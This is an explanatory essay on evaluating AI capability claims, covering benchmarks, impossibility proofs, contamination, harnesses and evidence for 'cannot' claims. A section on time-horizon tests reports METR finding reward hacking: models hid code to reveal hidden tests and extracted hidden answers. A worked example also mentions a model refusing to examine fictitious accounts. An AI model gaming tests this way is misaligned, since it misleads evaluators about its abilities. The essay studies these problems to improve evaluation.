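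They had some grounds for making this distinction. Seven months earlier, before o1 existed, Kambhampati and colleagues had written in a footnote to their 2024 paper that step-by-step prompts or training data change the nature of the original prompt or training, so the distinction was not invented to rescue the claim. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also identifies training as the main difference. Earlier models mostly learned to predict the next word, whereas reasoning models go through several further stages meant to teach them to reason.

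Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, still write one token after another. R1, whose weights are public, solved 157 of the problems set by Corrêa and colleagues. The argument about constant time per token applies to R1 as much as to GPT-4, but like the 2020 argument about GPT-3 and recursion, it is weak against a model that writes many tokens before it answers. In 2025, Kambhampati's own group described this extra writing as a standard way to improve language models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) objects to calling it thinking, but whether it helps a model plan is a separate question.

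The disagreement depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In some experiments, the original model caught up with the one trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts at each problem. That suggests the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Other work found that trained models produced solutions that the original model never did.

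The older models may already have been able to plan if given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct plan, in which case the claim that they cannot plan was false under those conditions. If the later training created the ability instead, the claim may have been true of the older models. Either way, it was a poor guide to what companies would soon be able to build with a modified version of the same technology.

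A claim explicitly limited to models without reasoning training would have held up much better. GPT-4.1, which did not have the training that Corrêa and colleagues think probably explains GPT-5's success, solved 20 of their 360 ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. But if critics treat each successful system as a new method, no success can ever refute their claim about the old one. They can avoid this by saying in advance which changes to the training or answering procedure would produce a different method.

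### ARC-AGI-2 and the critics of language models

In another case, later reasoning models succeeded where an earlier one had failed. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and by the middle of 2026 the best systems scored above 90%.

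The low score is still accurate about o3, but anyone who took it to show that reasoning models could not solve such puzzles was proved wrong about a year later. Because o3 was already a reasoning model, a switch from ordinary language models to reasoning models does not explain the improvement. The later systems also differed from o3 in ways other than training, including how much computing they used. Developers had a well-known target and public examples to practise on, so the 90% score is better evidence about puzzles of this kind than about abstract reasoning in general.

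Planning scores and grid puzzles do not settle the broader doubts of two well-known critics. *AGI has arrived*, an article in Expansión, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence. His claim is about one system and does not depend on any conclusion about the method used to build it, so a reader can accept it and still expect a later model to succeed.

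Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, claims that language models as a method are not a workable route to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported the same month in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. A system could solve every problem described here and still fall far short of that goal, so these successes do not refute him. But the failures of particular models can't establish his claim either. Establishing it requires a reason that applies to every language model, such as his long-standing argument that text carries too little information about the physical world. Many current models also learn from images, so whether that argument covers them again depends on what counts as a language model.

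## What do impossibility proofs rule out?

Unlike failed tests, a mathematical proof can show that no network in a class can do a task, even one that nobody has built yet. But the proof covers only networks that meet its assumptions, and a network that breaks one of them may succeed.

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. A single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so each weight must be greater than *t*. The two weights together are then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

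This argument excludes every possible pair of weights, so no training could help. But the proof covers only a single neuron, and three neurons can do the task. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 only if both are, and the third subtracts the second's output from the first's.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known proofs of this kind are in *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. It studies a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. In the book's version, a set of features each output 0 or 1 depending on some of the inputs, and a final unit compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

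One of the book's main examples is parity, which is the question of whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of *n* inputs only if at least one feature depends on all *n* of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a perceptron always gets parity right and that no feature depends on more than *k* inputs. Reordering the inputs doesn't change their parity, so we can average the weighted sum over every possible reordering, and the average will still be on the correct side of the threshold.
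2. The averaged sum depends only on *m*, the number of 1s, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
3. The sum has to be above the threshold when *m* is odd and below it when *m* is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*.
4. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*.

If each feature can depend on at most ten inputs, no perceptron can compute the parity of eleven, however many features it has.

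*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network from 1986 that computes parity. David Rumelhart and colleagues put a layer of *n* hidden units between the inputs and the output. The first hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for three 1s and 0 for four. Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that such a network can learn parity from random starting weights.

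This network doesn't contradict the theorem, because every hidden unit receives all *n* inputs. If each unit received only a few, the proof would apply even after training, because it covers every feature that depends on only a few inputs. A network with more layers can avoid the limit even if each unit has few connections, by computing the parity of pairs of inputs, then of pairs of those results, and so on.

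### How researchers read the book

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, said that *Perceptrons* had shown serious limits of one-layer networks. He agreed that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, which in the usual story stopped research until the 1980s, but said it had demonstrated "something much less". He conceded that the book was misleading in suggesting that one-layer networks were the heart of the field, and that there was some hostility behind the research, partly because he thought neural networks were wasting funds. But he pointed out that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons can do.

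Minsky and Papert had themselves encouraged the broader reading. In a 1971 report to their funders, they wrote that almost nothing was known about perceptrons with an extra layer, but that they believed these could do little more than the simple kind. They had no proof of this. In 1988 Papert still warned that the new networks, which had been demonstrated only on toy problems, might scale very badly. One of them had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn "exclusive or". Networks with hundreds of billions of weights have since succeeded, which goes against his warning.

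The dates don't fit the usual story very well either. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) shows that researchers knew the main limits years before the book came out. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" to illustrate what one layer could not do. He added that more layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to find one and failed. Widrow told Olazaran that this failure was the main reason he stopped working on neural networks. His group had turned to other engineering problems by the mid-1960s, so the book can't have caused him to leave the field. The group lacked a training method, but no proof showed that there wasn't one.

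Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the view that researchers had to abandon neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which computers are programmed to manipulate symbols by rules. His earlier thesis assumes that social processes settle scientific disputes, so his work is not a neutral test of that explanation. The 1961 review and Widrow's account are better evidence, and they suggest that the field was already in trouble when *Perceptrons* was published. The book may still have discouraged funders and newcomers after 1969.

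### Parity in transformers

Parity also became a test case for transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from other tokens to each token's list. A head that uses *soft attention*, as in practical models, takes a weighted average over the tokens. A head that uses *hard attention*, which is easier to analyse, copies from the one token with the highest score.

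Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity at every length if it must answer immediately after reading the string. The proof sets a small share of the bits to values that capture the attention of the first layer's heads, then does the same for each layer above. The answer then depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* doesn't grow with the length of the string. A long enough string therefore contains a bit that doesn't affect the answer, even though flipping any bit changes the parity. The result holds for arbitrarily large weights and unlimited numerical precision.

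Hahn proved less about soft attention. If the network's operations are smooth, changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the network's final activity by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The probabilities it assigns to "odd" and "even" therefore approach chance as strings get longer. But the network could still assign the correct answer a slightly higher probability every time.

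Chiang and Cholak showed this is possible by writing out the weights of a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity at any length. The first layer averages the bits to find the share of 1s, and uses that share to mark the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. In a string with five 1s, the network marks position five, which is odd. The network made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its margin is tiny, as Hahn's theorem requires. By their formula, the correct answer for a string of 999 symbols gets a probability of at most about 0.5000005.

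Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers on parity, with many settings, and never succeeded. Rosenblatt had proved that his training rule would always find suitable weights for a one-layer perceptron if they existed, but transformers have no such guarantee. Chiang and Cholak therefore distinguish between whether a network can recognise a pattern, whether it can do so with high confidence, and whether it can learn to.

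When the claims are theorems about an architecture, "cannot" is less fragile than "can", the reverse of the usual pattern. If a theorem proves that no choice of weights lets an architecture do a task, the result holds for every trained network with that architecture, including after any fine-tuning. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that any existing model has them.

Chiang and Cholak's network also requires the length of the string in advance, because it labels each position with its number divided by the length. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) remove this and other impractical requirements with a four-layer design. They also prove that one layer is never enough.

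### Writing intermediate steps

All these results are about transformers that answer immediately. A transformer that writes intermediate steps could instead keep a running tally. For the string 1011, it would write "odd, odd, even, odd" and answer with the last word. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, not on the whole string. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the steps help with calculation that has to happen in sequence, because a transformer already does a great deal in parallel.

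The theorems compare transformers with circuits and ordinary computers. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps place them inside the class TC⁰. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, gates that can take majority votes, and a gate count that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

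In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied transformers with *logarithmic precision*, where the number of digits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of intermediate steps may grow as a power of the input length.

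Linear equations are a more concrete example. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a proof by Feng and colleagues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision cannot solve them directly but can if it writes out the steps. The impossibility result depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues acknowledge that whether some of these classes differ is still an open question.

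| Result | Layers | Precision | Steps before the answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn, hard attention | Fixed number | Unlimited | None | Cannot compute parity at every length |
| Hahn, soft attention | Fixed number | Unlimited | None | Confidence on parity falls to chance |
| Chiang and Cholak | Two | Unlimited | None | Some weights compute parity |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | One | Unlimited | None | Cannot compute parity |
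| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Four | Unlimited | None | Some weights compute parity |
| Feng and colleagues | Fixed number | Logarithmic | None | Cannot solve linear equations, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed number | Logarithmic | Up to a power of the input length | Some weights solve any given problem in P, and none solve a problem outside it |

These theorems offer one possible explanation for why Kojima's request for step-by-step answers raised scores, but they don't show that trained models use their steps in this way. A proof can still show that a token budget is too small for a problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites work that calculates the minimum number of intermediate steps needed for various problems.

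### Limits that no elicitation removes

With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But no computer can solve every problem. The best-known unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose that a program H could always determine whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is then wrong about whether D stops when given its own text, so H cannot exist. The proof covers every system that a computer could simulate, including a language model with any prompt, tools, token budget or fine-tuning.

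Missing information sets another kind of limit. Suppose a machine picks a random six-digit code, and a model has no access to the code or anything that depends on it. One guess has a one in a million chance of being right, whatever elicitation method is used. A thousand different guesses have a 0.1% chance, and a million are certain to include the code. So here too, the claim that the model cannot guess the code needs a limit on attempts.

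The claim also depends on the code being random and secret. If a person chose it, birthdays would be good first guesses. If somebody posted it online, the system might find it with a search tool or have seen it in its training data. In practice, these assumptions are harder to verify than the arithmetic.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The halting theorem shows that any method for deciding whether programs halt must fail on some program, but not how often it will fail on the programs people write. Suppose 95 of 100 student programs stop within a minute and the other five run forever. A checker that runs each program for a minute and labels the unfinished ones "runs forever" gets all 100 right. It would mislabel a program that counts for two minutes and then stops, but none of the students wrote one.

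Undecidability can't by itself explain a low score on a fixed list of test questions, because some program contains the right answers to that list. Similarly, results about growing inputs don't by themselves rule out success on inputs of limited length. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that computes parity perfectly up to that length, although it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows. He concludes that his results are not necessarily conclusive evidence of practical limits. His theorem therefore doesn't imply that a language model will fail to compute the parity of a twenty-bit string.

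Merrill and Sabharwal's result has the same limitation. Chess generalised to boards of every size is provably outside P, so no transformer covered by their theorem can play it perfectly on all boards. A computer can still beat every human on the usual eight-by-eight board.

Some proofs do apply to typical cases. The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that one layer is not enough uses *average sensitivity*, which is the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length *n*. For parity it is *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as the square root of *n*, so the average share of bits that affect the answer shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

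A one-layer transformer must therefore get parity wrong on many long strings. If it were wrong on only 10% of the strings of some length, then at least 80% of all single-bit flips would connect two strings that it gets right, and each of those flips would change its answer. The theorem rules that out for long enough strings. The same reasoning excludes any error rate that stays below 50% by a fixed margin, so on long random strings a one-layer transformer does hardly better than chance.

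## When does a claim that a system can do something fail?

An impossibility proof can refute a "can" claim, but evaluators usually withdraw such claims for more ordinary reasons. Allowing more conditions never makes a true "can" claim false, but the claim may have been false from the start. The system may have passed by luck, from memory or by cheating, or the scaffold may have solved the task for it. The claim may also cover untested cases and fail on one of them.

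### Lucky successes

Evaluators who want a model's best performance try many set-ups and keep the highest score, which favours set-ups that did well by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% with each of 40 prompts, and evaluators test each prompt on 20 fresh questions. Each prompt has a 4.8% chance of scoring 50% or more, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 40 will. The evaluators would then probably report, wrongly, that the right prompt gets the model to 50%.

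Evaluators can guard against this by running the winning prompt again on 20 new questions, where it again has only a 4.8% chance of reaching 50%. A wider search makes a "cannot" claim more credible, but it also makes this second run more necessary for a "can" claim.

### Remembered answers

Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has already seen each one with its label. His score shows that he recognises those vases, but not whether he could detect a new forgery. A language model's score has the same limitation if its training data contained the test items, a problem known as contamination.

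OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that test. The test's 500 tasks come from real repairs to 12 public Python projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did this in one case when given only the task's ID.

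This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, but such knowledge doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

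Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the set, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore account for the whole rise, but we can't conclude that it did, because earlier models may have solved some of the 31 as well.

The same audit also undermined "cannot" claims. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description left out, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention; in one case, the description covered a single fault and the tests covered three. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an honest solver could score at most about 84% on the full benchmark.

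OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

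The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the set. That minimum is about 14% using the engineers' count of broken tasks (34.1%) and about 8% using the agents' count (27.4%). Some of those passes may be good repairs that happened to satisfy a bad test, but others could be incomplete repairs, lucky guesses or remembered answers.

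### Cheating on time-horizon tests

Reward hacking can inflate a score even when the tasks are new to the model. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

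| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The suite has few of the longer tasks, which have the most influence on an estimate in this range. METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. It had also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

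Counting the cheating runs as successes is clearly wrong if the claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol can do the work. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But if the reviewers missed any cheating, even the 11.3-hour estimate would be too high. METR instead based its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

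OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. Anyone who had used the first estimate to claim that the model could do ten-hour tasks would have had to withdraw the claim.

METR's reviewers could re-examine successes because each one left a transcript. They use language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then check. A wrong "cannot" claim leaves no such record, because nobody ran the set-up that would have worked.

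### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

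| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different test harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a big improvement.

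How much of the 99.9% is due to the model depends on what the Provider Adapter contributes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

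OpenAI's explanation is plausible, although the company benefits if people use its own interface. The two settings give the model no information about the games and only let it use what it has already worked out. It therefore seems fair to credit the model with the ability, as we would someone who solves a puzzle with a notebook. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it lets readers compare companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness.

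ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

A scaffold contributes more to a system's success if it already contains the solution method. If a language model only translates a planning problem into the format that a classical planner reads, and the planner finds the solution, the system can plan but the model may not be able to. Evaluators can check how much the scaffold contributes by putting a weaker model in it. If the score barely changes, most of the success is due to the scaffold. Naptime passes this check, because it raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow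 tests far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

On the orthodox analysis, a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. By that standard, Kevin can detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin add a condition to exclude cases like his. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across queries, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They call such an output "trying", but don't claim that models try in the way people do.

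They also propose a test of whether an output counts as trying. The output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. Their example is a model that answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. It gives the right answer again, but it would still output 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so it isn't adding. Or suppose the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to pick 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would probably change that answer, although the sum is the same.

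Evaluators can apply the same idea to contaminated tests, for instance by altering a program so that the published repair no longer works. A model that had memorised the repair would probably fail, while one that had diagnosed the original fault would have a fair chance of diagnosing the new one.

Harding and Sharadin's full procedure is to run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheating runs were attempts to pass the grader, so the procedure would discard them, which gives the estimate of 71 hours. That estimate was so uncertain because discarding those runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about an ability when a model "tries" on only a few queries.

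Excluding outputs where a system didn't attempt the task also weakens claims that it cannot do the task. For example, GPT-3's blank lines and extra French phrases would no longer count as failed translations. An evaluator would have to measure how well GPT-3 translated when it did attempt to.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge some problems with their analysis. For some tasks, including translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so evaluators can't check that the output stays the same. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. And if training ensured that no prompt could make a model produce hate speech, we would probably say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To deal with this last problem, they suggest also requiring that some action practically available to the model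 would lead to the result.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, it is similarly unclear whether to credit the original model or the fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned network as a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the computation needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

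A model that does well after a little training may have learned the ability from that training. For example, the near-perfect tic-tac-toe scores in AISI's auditing contest might come from copying a single game against an opponent that never varied its moves. An evaluator could check by making the opponent play differently, or by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably supplied the ability.

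Harding and Sharadin's distinction between trying and succeeding also helps to classify other methods. They argue that worked examples in a prompt partly serve to show the model which task to attempt, whereas step-by-step prompts make it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training that rewards answers people prefer mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful requests, but leaves most of the underlying abilities in place.

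If a model's weights are public, whether fine-tuning reveals or adds an ability makes little difference to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker gets the ability either way. The distinction matters more when only the developer can train the model, because success after fine-tuning does not show that an ordinary user could get the same result with a prompt.

### "Can" as "does so every time"

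A claim that a system can do something may be false even when every recorded success was genuine, because people often use "can" to mean that the system does it reliably across cases. Let *Q* be the set of cases the claim covers, such as all programs in a certain language, and let *s*(*B*, *q*) be the success rate on case *q* under set-up *B*. The system has the reliable ability if at least one set-up *B* in the range *R* gives *s*(*B*, *q*) ≥ *t* for every *q* in *Q*.

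Now widen the cases from *Q* to a larger set *Q*′ that includes all of *Q*.

1. Under any set-up *B*, the lowest success rate in *Q*′ is no higher than the lowest in *Q*, because every case in *Q* is also in *Q*′.
2. So if *B* reaches *t* on every case in *Q*′, it also reaches *t* on every case in *Q*.
3. If no set-up reaches *t* on every case in *Q*, then none does so on every case in *Q*′.

Adding cases can therefore turn "can" into "cannot", but never the reverse. Adding set-ups still works the other way round:

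| Change to the claim | A true "can reliably" | A true "cannot reliably" |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more set-ups | Stays true | May become false |
| Include more cases | May become false | Stays true |

Suppose a model in one fixed set-up repairs 65% of Python programs, 55% of JavaScript programs and 20% of COBOL programs, and each language is treated as a case with a pass mark of 50%. The claim that the model can reliably repair Python programs is then true, and it stays true if it is extended to JavaScript. Extending it to COBOL makes it false, and adding more languages cannot make it true again.

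A claim based on an average, by contrast, can fail and then hold again as cases are added. With equal weights, the three languages average about 47%, which is below the pass mark. Adding a fourth language with a 90% success rate raises the average to 57.5%, so the verdict returns to "can", even though the model is no better at COBOL. Evaluators who report an average should say which cases it covers and in what proportions.

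If a claim that a system can reliably do a task specifies the set-up, as claims about finished products usually do, one failing case refutes it. If users may choose the prompt, refuting the claim takes a failing case for every prompt, though the cases can differ. For example, some prompts may work on Python but not COBOL, and others on COBOL but not Python. If no prompt works on both, the claim fails even though each language has a working prompt. A scaffold that picks the right prompt for each language would be a new set-up and could restore the claim.

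### How reliable are recent models?

Time horizons are averages, so they don't show that a model can do every task of a given length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a breakdown for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The claim that GPT-5 can do two-hour software tasks is therefore false if it means all such tasks, though it holds for many.

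Even a perfect record over a few trials is weak evidence that a system is reliable. METR runs each task six times, and a model with an 80% chance of success on each run has a 26% chance of succeeding all six times. Six straight successes rule out only success rates below about 61%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates below 99% takes about 300 straight successes, as many as the straight failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate.

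Tests that change irrelevant details measure another kind of reliability. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, switching to random names lowered GPT-5's score from 57% to 42%, but lowered the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 68% to 64%. With a pass mark of 50%, the claim that GPT-5 can solve these problems fails once it covers both kinds of names, while the same claim about Gemini holds. Even Gemini may not have solved the same problems both times, since its totals are consistent with solving anywhere from 116 to 231 of the 360 problems in both versions.

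A claim covers a much wider range of cases when it extends test results to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and most cover software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A claim that an agent can do a programmer's two-hour jobs covers those cases too.

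METR does not report a time horizon at 99% reliability. Doing so would require many more tasks, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If one task in fifty has a test that rejects every correct answer, even a perfect system will score only 98%.

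## What evidence would justify saying that a system cannot do something?

An evaluator can justify a "cannot" claim by limiting it to stated conditions, a success rate and a date, searching hard for success within those limits, and showing that the same search finds the ability in systems that have it. Suppose an exam board sets trainee auditors a take-home exercise in which they look for the one false payment that examiners have hidden in a company's accounts. The board plans to let candidates use the AI assistant built into its exam software. A board member gives the assistant twenty exercises with the same plain prompt, gets twenty wrong answers, and writes, "The model cannot find a false payment in company accounts."

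*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Here they don't match, because the claim covers every prompt, all company accounts and any date, while the test covered one prompt on one afternoon. The twenty failures rule out success rates above about 14%, and only for that prompt.

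### Setting up the test

The board wants to know what candidates could get from the assistant during the exam. Candidates may write any prompt but can't change the model's weights. The assistant can open spreadsheets and run code, and the software allows four million tokens per exercise. The board decides to redesign the exercise if the assistant can find the false payment at least 20% of the time. So it needs to test the claim that no prompt a candidate could write would get the assistant to 20% within these limits.

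The claim needs a date even if it names the exact model version, because people may find better prompts for the same weights.

The board divides its 200 unpublished exercises before going further. As a rule of thumb, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The board sets aside 4 exercises for exploring, 140 for tuning and 56 for the final score.

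Using separate tasks for the final test keeps tuning from inflating the score. But METR (2024) warns in its elicitation guidelines that a set-up fitted too closely to the tuning tasks can do worse on new ones. The lower score would make a "cannot" claim look better supported than it is, so METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version.

### Reading the failures

The transcripts of the twenty failures show which attempts tested the ability. METR's guidelines sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Real failures have no obvious fix, and tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task but may hurt performance on others.

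| What happened | Attempts | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The software cut off most of the accounts before the model received them | 12 | Spurious |
| The model refused to examine private financial records | 3 | Spurious |
| The model checked payments one at a time until it ran out of tokens | 2 | Tradeoff |
| The model searched all the accounts and picked an innocent payment | 3 | Real |

Only the last three attempts fully tested whether the assistant could recognise a false payment, and three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%. In one of those attempts, the assistant named the right supplier but the wrong payment. This still counts as a failure, but it is a reason to expect a better set-up to help.

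Under METR's guidelines, evaluators correct every spurious failure, even in the final test, by fixing the problem and rerunning the attempt or by counting it as a success. They try to fix real failures during tuning, then count any that remain as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. An evaluator who wants a low score could abuse this discretion, so METR says excluding or rerunning attempts should not lower the total score. It also suggests that a third party review the transcripts.

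Nobody can read every transcript in a large test. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a paper CAISI wrote with AISI and others on building and validating software that scans transcripts. The International Network advises checking such software against human judgements on a sample of transcripts.

### Can the test register a success?

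The board fixes the file handling and adds a note that the accounts are fictitious. It then runs a *positive control*, which tests the method on a system known to have the ability. METR recommends applying the whole procedure to a reference model to see whether the score is about what evaluators expect.

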